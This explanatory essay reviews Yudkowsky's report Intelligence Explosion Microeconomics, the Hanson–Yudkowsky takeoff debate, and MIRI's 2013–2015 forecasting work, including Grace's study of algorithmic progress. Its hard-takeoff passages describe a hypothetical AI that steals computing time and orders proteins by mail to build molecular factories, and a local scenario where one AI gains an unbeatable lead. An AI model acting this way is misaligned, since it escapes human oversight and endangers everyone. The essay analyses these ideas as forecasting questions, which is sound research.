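# Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics and MIRI's strategy and forecasting research, 2013–2015

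## What question did the report ask?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is a 93-page technical report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI published it on 29 April 2013 with a short notice, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released*, and Yudkowsky last revised it on 13 September. In it, Yudkowsky asks whether a machine that uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent would improve faster with each round or soon run out of improvements worth making. He had a firm opinion about the answer, but he presented the question to economists and modellers as an open problem because nobody had worked it out formally.

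### Good's argument and the missing models

The idea dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would end up far behind.

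Good's argument needs a premise about the size of the gains. If each machine designs a better successor but each gain is half the size of the one before, the improvements never stop, yet they add up to no more than twice the first gain. Yudkowsky found such a premise in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2012 called it the "proportionality thesis", which holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky asked whether anything like this is true, which is a quantitative question. He left it to others to rebut the arguments that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle.

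Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute changed its name on 30 January 2013. Singularity University had just bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and MIRI (2013) wanted to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI had also handed its rationality courses to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left research as its main work. MIRI (2013) gave most of that year's research budget to mathematics, with a smaller role for what it called strategic research, or work on how the future of AI is likely to unfold and which actions would improve it. Yudkowsky spent most of January to March on strategic research, which led to the report.

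In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". Hanson doubted that a single project could outpace the rest of the world. MIRI collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with the report as its last chapter. Yudkowsky announced the report in *New report*, calling it a compact and "hopefully more coherent" successor to the debate.

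Economists already had models in which machines speed up growth, and Yudkowsky distinguished his question from theirs. In a 1998 model by Hanson, computers run emulations of human brains, so anyone with capital can turn it into skilled labour, and the world economy then doubles within months. The emulated workers are no cleverer than the people they copy, but they are cheaper and there are more of them.

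Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had reached the same conclusion in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), which reviewed a range of growth models and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In a standard model, knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. If φ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially; if φ is greater than 1, it reaches infinity in a finite time. The model closest to Good's idea came from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In his model, AIs join the community of computer scientists, and the price of computing falls faster as that community grows. If computing power per dollar starts out doubling every four years, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years at one level of spending on AI, and in about eleven years at a tenth of that level.

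In Solomonoff's model, though, the community grows only in effective headcount, and the equations don't let a smarter researcher design a still smarter one. Sandberg ended by remarking on the "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. He thought this might be the most important problem in the field. It was also the hardest, since solving it seemed to require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least finding a way to bound their abilities and growth. Yudkowsky started from Sandberg's remark about the lack of models.

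### The pile and the number k

Yudkowsky explained his question using the example of the first artificial nuclear reactor, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Each layer of bricks raised k by giving neutrons more chances to hit an atom before leaving the pile, and Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

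On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings multiplied the count by about 16,000.

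The k of Fermi's pile was 1.0006. At that value the number of neutrons takes about 1,150 generations to double, and a generation can be extremely short. Doubling took two minutes in the pile because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, those that the split itself releases, k was 0.9946, which is too low to sustain a reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. In a nuclear explosion k may be around 2.3.

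For a mind, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. If k stays constant, a first gain of one unit grows to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which is two units when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. The total has no limit once k reaches 1, the value Chalmers's thesis implies if read literally. Delay matters as much for minds as for neutrons. An AI that rewrites its own software benefits immediately, while one that needs better chips may have to wait for someone to build a factory.

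Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison fails in two ways. First, an AI will look for a way around whatever slows it down, whereas uranium bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out. Microeconomics studies agents that seek the best return on what they invest, which explains the title. Second, Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical, but nobody understood thinking that well. Yudkowsky hoped at most to learn whether k for a self-improving AI lies below 1, just above it or far above it.

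### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

If k is below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle. People who expect a fizzle point out that for most interesting tasks in computer science, each equal step in performance requires exponentially more computing. An AI that puts work w into improving itself would then gain only log(w). In this scenario, engineers can build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such machines achieve only logarithmically more than one, and human beings are cheaper to produce than the machines. Chipmakers stop building factories because faster chips hardly help, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

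With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Adding it to the original 1,000 gives a second return of log(1,006.908), or 6.915. In the sequence as Yudkowsky prints it, every round starts from the original 1,000 plus only the latest return, so the third value is again 6.915 and the sequence converges, as he wrote. But an AI that reinvests would presumably keep its earlier gains as well. Its third round would then start from 1,013.822 and return 6.921, and later returns would keep growing without limit, though very slowly. The AI would need about 137 rounds to double its first 1,000, and by then each round would bring in 7.6. Logarithmic returns therefore rule out an explosion but do not halt progress. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's announcement had earlier objected to a version of the formula, log(w) + log(log(w)) + …, in which some logarithm eventually turns negative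 and the next one is undefined.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is intelligence combustion. The world economy is full of clever agents who reinvest what they earn, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, moving from human brains to computers would not change that pattern, and no single AI would matter much next to seven billion people. AIs would gradually take over the world's mental work as they got cheaper. Growth would speed up smoothly, perhaps until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year, and people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

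The explosion itself needs a prompt k far above 1. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously because evolution improved the brains of human ancestors without exponentially growing effort, and because people have never been able to reinvest their gains in better brains. In his scenario of a "hard takeoff", or "AI-go-FOOM", an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on many more computers. By the time those easy gains run out, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories and then much faster processors.

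As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the three stories differ in more than k, because each makes many auxiliary assumptions. The explosion story, for example, depends on a short route from mail-order proteins to molecular factories. No value of k guarantees that such a route exists or that an AI would find it.

### What Yudkowsky left out

Yudkowsky set aside anything outside the AI that might prevent an intelligence explosion, such as a worldwide monitoring regime or an economic collapse. He considered these issues separately to avoid a circular argument, in which someone dismisses the question of whether an explosion is possible because a monitoring regime will prevent it, then dismisses the question of whether the regime might fail because an explosion is impossible.

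Yudkowsky also set aside the AI's motives. Its makers might design it to improve slowly, but that would be worth the effort only if it would otherwise improve quickly. He therefore asked how quickly a rational agent could improve if it tried as hard as it could and faced only obstacles that already exist, such as ordinary firewalls. The answer would be an upper limit on the speed, and he accepted that a forecast of real events might have to include the factors he had set aside.

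Eliezer Yudkowsky did not fix a definition of intelligence in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He wrote that someone who asks why fire is hot should not have to begin by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, and can simply point at the bright hot stuff. His working definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means the ability to steer events toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, in many different fields and with little computation. He doubted that this definition would be useful here because history leaves few measurements of anything like it.

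A badly chosen definition can also seem to settle the matter. One author had defined self-improvement as a rise in a system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the system. In an isolated deterministic system, this complexity provably rises only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can invent powerful technology without any such rise. He was right, but he left his own terms loosely defined. The reader who objected to the logarithms also asked what units cognitive work is measured in, and without a unit nobody can put a number on k.

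### Three steps toward a model

Yudkowsky wanted modellers to turn the informal arguments into equations, mainly because writing an equation forces people to state their assumptions. He proposed three steps.

In Step One the modeller takes each stance alone and expresses it as growth curves, which relate a cumulative investment, such as computing power or programmers' time, to an output. The modeller then says which historical observations rule out which curves, and how the curves constrain each other (perhaps one must always lie below another). Nobody knows exactly how hard it was for natural selection to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, so the modeller should keep the range of curves that the observations don't rule out, rather than fit a single best one.

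Step Two puts the stances into one common model, whose parts readers could combine to reproduce any of them. A large table would list which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations are hard to reconcile with them. The modeller judges the stances only in Step Three, starting with a space of models broad enough to contain something like the truth. The modeller gives simple and regular models more weight, then updates the weights according to how well each model accounts for history. Sampling from the result yields a probability for any question about the explosion. The modeller can check the model by deleting parts of it and seeing whether the rest can predict them.

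Step Three looks fragile. Where historical data is scarce, the results will depend heavily on the starting weights, and two modellers may disagree about which curve is simplest. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the step might fail for lack of data, and that macroeconomists with formal models still argue over basic policy. He expected it to answer a handful of yes-or-no questions at best, and said he would believe a surprising answer only if he could translate it back into a simple argument. He already expected a hard takeoff, because he thought history falsifies most of the regular curves that don't lead to one.

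### Which questions have answers

Some questions seemed to him both useful for policy and possibly within reach:

- Could an AI duller than a human set off an explosion, because it can modify itself more easily than people can? This bears on how early to worry.
- How steep is the curve of self-improvement near the human level? The world's time to react depends on it.
- Is early growth smooth or jerky? If it is smooth, developers can be less nervous about a promising system that is still improving slowly.

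He had largely made up his mind on other questions, but thought a formal argument might persuade outsiders or reveal a mistake in his reasoning. These included whether anything qualitatively smarter than a human can exist, and whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one AI or across the world economy.

Yudkowsky expected little from modelling the date at which AI would arrive, though everyone at MIRI wanted to know it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a machine equal to the brain would need a hundred teraflops, or a hundred trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had forecast, but no machine equal to the brain appeared. The date depends on too many unknowns. Yudkowsky's median estimate for the date was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, a colleague at MIRI, and although both men gave very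 wide ranges, Yudkowsky thought the difference too large to ignore. He was equally doubtful about finding the best warning sign that a project is about to take off, or about comparing the effect of smarter researchers with that of a thousand times more computing power.

He thought the whole project was at least the size of a doctoral thesis. He asked for investigators who knew some mathematical economics and enough statistics to understand what goes wrong when a model has too many parameters. They needed enough of a feel for what equations mean to ask how logarithmic returns on brain size fit with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They also had to guard against bias, including the wish for a neutral or uncertain result, and write well enough to publish. They didn't need to know the existing literature, since a newcomer could skim the few debates and talk to the few people involved.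 MIRI would pay only for work that had a good chance of teaching it something new. It also set up a small private mailing list for technical discussion. Researchers could apply to join, and MIRI would share its own work on the subject there first.

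## Why did Yudkowsky expect large returns, and do his arguments hold?

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff mainly because of how the human brain evolved. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, yet it turned an ape's brain into a human one without any obvious sign of diminishing returns. He thought a mind that could deliberately redesign itself should do much better. Hanson distrusted arguments of this kind, so the two also argued about how to use the past to forecast something new.

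### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the present one. For example, people usually expect to finish their Christmas shopping earlier than they do, and imagining the details makes them even more optimistic. The date they finished last year is a better guide.

In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quoted in the report, Hanson applied this method to the whole history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when growth became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains (about 600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and industry (200). Based on that record, he thought another speedup might already be overdue. He expected the change to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month. He argued that new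 theories are easy to invent and nobody can check them against a distant future, so forecasters should rely on concepts that have already worked in areas we know well.

Yudkowsky answered with an argument from macroeconomics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve, in years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters need to know what causes a curve, its microfoundations, before trusting it under a new policy.

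Yudkowsky had once made a similar point to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart extended Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to when a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. But the chart's curve was based on the progress of human engineers. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so engineers running on computers might think a million times faster and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky saw no reason why they would still need 18 months for each doubling.

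He also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have always proved false. And he thought no one could know a doubling time as exactly as Hanson had stated it.

Hanson's growth model covered only copies of human minds and left out larger, faster or better-designed ones. After reading a draft of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it negligible, and that every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that these omissions all lower the forecast.

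The Lucas critique defeats Kurzweil's chart. It has less force against Hanson's list, because two of the four transitions were the arrival of new kinds of mind. Still, four events in 600 million years are very weak evidence for a forecast measured in weeks. The critique also doesn't show how much a trend will change once the researchers change, and Yudkowsky conceded that he could predict only the direction of that change.

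### Moore's Law folded in on itself

Moore's Law gives the simplest picture of what Yudkowsky called folding in, where the results of research speed up the researchers. Suppose engineers need 18 months of work to double the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, so speed becomes infinite after three years.

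In that version the engineers speed up only at the end of each doubling. In the continuous version, they always experience time as fast as their computers run. If s is the time they have experienced and t is calendar time, in units that make the speed of computers e^s, then ds/dt = e^s. The solution is s = −ln(c − t), where c depends on the starting speed. The speed is then 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite at t = c. For an 18-month doubling time, that happens after about 26 months.

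Yudkowsky had been asking what happens "when computers are doing the research" since he was 17, but by 2013 he no longer relied on this version of the argument. Physical limits would stop growth well short of infinity, and serial processing speeds had barely risen since 2004. An AI would also have quicker ways to improve than waiting for new chip factories. Most importantly, he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, since humans became the dominant species without having the fastest neurons. He kept the example because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

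*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post that appeared two days after the report, challenged the assumption that the engineers behind Moore's Law had stayed the same. Their genes had not changed, but their education, software and networks kept improving, so the observed curve already includes a good deal of feedback from progress into the engineers' own abilities. The report's own evidence supports this objection, because Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into each generation of chips. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement asked the blogger to propose a change to the model that would alter its conclusion.

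For example, if six of the 18 months go into building factories, and faster thinking does nothing to shorten them, each doubling will always take more than six months, and speed will grow exponentially instead of becoming infinite. Progress would still end up almost three times as fast as before, so the objection doesn't rule out acceleration. But speed becomes infinite only if every slow step speeds up along with the thinking.

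A post on the economics site Econlib (2013) doubted that gains in intelligence would feed back into further gains. It argued that clever people don't get cleverer with age, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. The report had already answered the first point by noting that no psychologist can edit their own neurons. The second is surely right in the long run, but it matters how far above human intelligence the levelling off begins, and Yudkowsky thought it was a long way. He pointed out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that humans do computer science with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people. He knew of no reason why improving intelligence should become sharply harder just above the human level.

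On LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky announced the report, many readers were more concerned with the writing. Several wanted a new introduction, and one gave up after four or five paragraphs. Another told Yudkowsky that a competent technical writer could turn the report into a publishable paper within a week. One of the more substantial exchanges was about protein folding. No known method solves the general form of this problem efficiently in the worst case, and one reader thought this might slow an AI down. Others replied that evolution could never have found useful proteins if the search were that hard in practice.

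### What the growth of the brain implies

The evolutionary argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which is then not available to the immune system or anything else. Over time, selection should balance energy use so that one more unit adds about as much to survival and reproduction in one organ as in another.

Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that it can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking brings little extra benefit, the spare energy is more useful elsewhere and the brain shrinks. But over the last few million years, the brains of human ancestors grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's while their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky inferred that the better algorithms had raised the return on additional brain. The Jevons paradox in economics is similar: more efficient lamps can lead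 people to spend more on lighting.

The argument rules out a law under which each equal gain in intelligence requires ten times the hardware, since human ancestors became more intelligent with only a fourfold increase in brain size. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it doesn't show how much cleverer a brain four times the size would be with the same algorithms. He also noted that it mixes the benefit of a larger brain for thinking with the benefit of thinking for reproduction. Greater intelligence doesn't always lead to more children; John von Neumann, for example, had one child.

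The inference also assumes that energy stayed about as scarce as before. A richer diet would have made a large brain easier to fuel, and brains could then have grown without any rise in returns. One LessWrong reader pointed out that brains had stopped growing at least 100,000 years ago, before many of the most impressive human achievements. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in the report that returns might have levelled off recently. He doubted that the birth canal had limited brain size, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. Another reader answered that this is much what we would see in a species at the limit, with most births safe and a few fatal.

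### How far can the returns have fallen?

Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence was timing. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. The choice of species is somewhat arbitrary, as he admitted, but brain sizes, tools and campfires also seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. If returns diminished steeply, other species should also have nearly caught up with humans. Many species are poisonous, for instance, and none has far better poison than the rest.

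Even over equal periods of time, selection on brains may have become far stronger as the ancestors of humans came to compete through intelligence. Yudkowsky replied with two results from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations, or about 15,000 years at 20 years per generation. A smaller advantage makes a mutation less likely to spread and slower to do so, so evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each mutation had collapsed.

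This argument limits the fall in returns less tightly than Yudkowsky suggested. At a thousandth of the original advantage, one mutation would need 15 million years to spread, which is far too long. At a tenth, it would have a 0.6% chance of spreading and would need about 150,000 years. That fits easily into the time since *Homo erectus*, especially as many mutations can spread at once. The formula also measures reproductive advantage, which may not rise in step with intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny difference in intelligence can bring a large reproductive advantage, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. His evidence rules out a collapse in returns but not a moderate decline.

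The evolutionary record is also subject to a selection effect, because intelligent beings can only look back on a planet where intelligence evolved. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock normally takes ten hours or more, the few who succeed will have spent similar times on every lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. In the same way, the record may not show that a step in evolution was very hard. But such steps should be spread fairly evenly across the history of life, and the period from *Australopithecus* to humans is too short to be a likely place for one, so the record of that period can probably be taken at face value.

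### Was the human advantage a one-time gain?

Much of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, such as landing on the Moon, may come from humans' far larger population and their use of language to build on one another's discoveries, and have little to do with individual brains. If language was a threshold that a species crosses only once, a smarter machine can't repeat the gain.

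Yudkowsky suggested that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge. People pass on knowledge slowly through speech and schooling, whereas AIs could copy whole skills from one machine to another. He acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little might bring most of the benefit, and that going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation might add much less. Against that, he cited the printing press, which seemed to bring larger returns than writing had. He also doubted that such a young species had already passed every important threshold.

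Yudkowsky admitted that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter. I think this is the strongest objection to the evolutionary argument, because all recorded technological progress happened with essentially the same brain. The more of the human advantage comes from culture, the less we can infer from it about the returns on better algorithms. Further thresholds may well exist, but we can't tell from the record how large they are.

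Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem in 2018. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him, evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at these things. Engineers, by contrast, try to make every AI system useful, and should find such changes while their systems are still weak. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

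Yudkowsky replied in a discussion with Christiano in September 2021. He said that a modest number of genetic changes had made apes competent in almost everything at once, so designs with that property exist and an AI project may come across one. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when designers aim for general ability, and thought it "very plausibly true" that the first general AIs would be weaker than humans. But he saw no reason why years should pass between a useful system and a dangerous one. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out at a k of 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001, even though the two piles are almost identical.

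As a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out, Yudkowsky and Christiano can both accept that simple, powerful changes to the chimpanzee brain existed and still disagree about whether human designers would overlook similar changes to their AIs. Christiano's objection therefore leaves Yudkowsky's claim about returns mostly intact, and even gives it some support by granting that small changes can bring large gains. But it does undermine the inference from a sudden leap in evolution to a sudden leap in AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes the related argument that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution.

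### More minds, faster minds or better minds

With a fixed amount of computing power, a designer can run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranked the returns as

quantity < (size, speed) < quality.

A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones in turn, but the reverse isn't always true, because some steps have to wait for others. Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers, but evidently didn't expect that to produce new chips twice as fast. Numbers can't always make up for quality either, since no number of chimpanzees can replace one human scientist. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power.

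His most vivid evidence on quantity was a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov had won with 10^14 synapses, the connections between brain cells, against the World's 10^18.

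Yudkowsky later noted in a correction that Kasparov had been reading the World team's forum during the game, so he could see his opponents' thinking but they couldn't see his. Yudkowsky said this weakened the evidence "substantially". The evidence would be limited even if Kasparov hadn't read the forum, because this was a single game and majority voting is a poor way to combine ideas. A LessWrong reader proposed a better test, in which teams of two, three and four players with known ratings would play many games.

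Yudkowsky also argued that science gains little from additional scientists. The number of published papers had grown exponentially, but he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He blamed bureaucracy and other human failings, which an AI expanding onto more computers might not share, though he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. He also listed another possible explanation, that the problems may be getting harder. In that case an AI would face the same rising difficulty, and the small gains from additional scientists would be evidence against large returns on reinvestment. Nothing in the report decides between the two explanations, so this part of his case is weak. The ranking is more secure, at least in placing better algorithms above mere numbers.

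### Waiting for experiments

An AI that thinks quickly may still have to wait for equipment or observations. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by telescope time, whereas mathematicians need little besides thought. Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than equipment. If equipment became the bottleneck, a sensible AI would invest in better equipment.

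But closed laboratories only show what limits research at human speed. To a mind running a million times faster, a three-day wait for mail-order proteins would seem to last more than 8,000 years. Yudkowsky accepted that slow instruments could hold back an otherwise explosive process, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. But he argued that the AI would be like a whole civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, and would learn all it could from existing data while looking for the quickest way to build faster tools. He expected mail-order proteins to provide a quick way, but whether they would depends on chemistry and engineering rather than on the returns on thinking.

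### One project or the whole world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where an explosion would happen. Even if knowledge produces more knowledge, the leading country need not pull steadily away from the rest. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had discovered. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because useful genes could not pass between the two species. Whether one AI pulls away from the others therefore depends largely on how easily improvements spread.

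In Yudkowsky's local scenario, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. One project finds a better algorithm, and its AI turns a seven-day lead into an advantage that no rival can overcome. In the global scenario, many similar AIs trade improvements, and each earns more by selling a discovery than by keeping it secret. Humans could fall behind in either scenario, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

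A LessWrong reader objected that if investment worked like a chain reaction, the investor with the best returns would own the Earth by now. The reply under Yudkowsky's announcement was that one species more or less owns it. Hanson later compared the local scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot", in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director when the report came out, reproduced on his website. Hanson pointed out that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance.

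Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario mainly because he expected very large returns. If one discovery leads to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival will make the same discovery in time. This argument depends on the size of the returns, which is uncertain. If they are smaller, the ease of copying matters much more. Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable", because chess programs had improved faster once their makers began sharing code.

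## What did MIRI's strategy research produce, and why did it stop?

Yudkowsky had argued largely from evolution, where nobody can measure the effort behind each improvement. MIRI looked for better data in computer science and commissioned a study of how quickly people improve algorithms. But it had already decided to spend most of its research budget on mathematics. In June 2014 it announced that it would finish a few strategic projects and leave most of the rest to others.

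### A year of strategic research

In its plan for 2013, MIRI distinguished strategic research from two other kinds of work. Expository research explains ideas that have circulated only in conversation or on mailing lists. Friendly AI research is the technical work on building a self-improving AI with humane values. Some of its problems are still philosophical, such as how to extrapolate human values. Others are precise enough for mathematicians, such as the "Löbian obstacle", a result in logic that seems to stop an AI from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky had labelled "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" an open problem in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser classed it as strategic research.

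In February 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's strategic and expository work from the previous year. He counted four papers MIRI had published itself and four aimed at journals, two of which were still under consideration. Staff and associates had also contributed four chapters, written in 2011 and 2012, to a book from the academic publisher Springer. He also listed nine long blog analyses, 14 short ones and 16 interviews with experts. The subjects ranged from choosing embryos for intelligence to races between AI projects. Staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

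Two of these pieces were about when AI would arrive, a question that Yudkowsky didn't expect to yield much. Fallenstein and Mennen asked what anyone can say about it "when we know so little". In his blog post "When Will AI Be Created?", Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident either that AI would arrive within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. The post was the most popular piece of the year, with about 15,500 page views. The page for Yudkowsky's report had about 3,500, not counting downloads of the report itself.

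### Progress in six fields

Muehlhauser named one study that had grown out of Yudkowsky's report. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was written by Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at MIRI, and released by MIRI on 2 August 2013. Grace reasoned that if the smartest minds of the future are software, they may improve as quickly as people can improve algorithms. If algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She added that the real rate could be higher, because superhuman researchers would probably be more productive than human ones.

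Grace separated the gains from better algorithms from those due to faster computers by comparing old and new programs on the same machine where she could. Elsewhere she estimated hardware's contribution and subtracted it from the total.

Grace's most detailed data came from competitions in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, and similar ones in 2011. She compared the best times on 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. On average, a problem took 35% less time after two years, which is 19% less per year, or a doubling of speed about every three years. The yearly reduction was 13% from 2007 to 2009 and 36% from 2009 to 2011. Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds improved over twice as fast as those that had taken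 less than one. Grace's summary gives a lower figure of 5–15% per year, although the overall averages in her tables, which include randomly generated problems, run from 12% to 29%.

Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.) Here the contribution of hardware was harder to estimate. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against one another at different speeds, and each extra level of look-ahead added about 200 points, or less at higher ratings. By another estimate, each level needs a sixfold increase in speed. If speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes about five, so hardware alone would add almost 40 of the 50 points a year.

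Grace thought it implausible that software had contributed so little. On equal hardware, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006, and almost all of that gain came in one jump in 2008, with Deep Rybka 3. She called the estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware having caused about half of the progress.

The fastest improvement was in mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On 1,852 practical problems, the speed of CPLEX, a commercial solver, roughly doubled every year between its 1991 and 2007 versions, apparently on the same machine. But this field had attracted attention because it had improved so much, so it is a poor guide to other fields.

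Grace's summary of the six fields, with game playing split into chess and Go, was roughly as follows:

| Field | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year | little, since the machines were similar |
| Chess programs | 50 Elo points a year | about half |
| Go programs | one stone of handicap a year | about half |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in speed | about half |
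| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | speed doubles every year | none, on one machine |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

She concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, a rough summary of very different cases. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months to two years, mixed integer programming improved faster than hardware, while SAT solvers improved about half as fast as hardware according to her tables, and even more slowly according to her summary.

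These figures measure only output, but estimating k also requires knowing how much work went into each gain, which Grace could seldom find out. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is hard to tell how many hours they spend on it or how many ideas they borrow. The same steady progress would mean constant returns if the number of researchers had stayed the same, and steeply falling returns if it had grown tenfold. Her data are more direct evidence on whether progress is smooth or jerky, one of the questions Yudkowsky had listed as answerable. Over periods of a few years, chess, Go and factoring had improved fairly steadily, with the chess jump of 2008 as the main exception.

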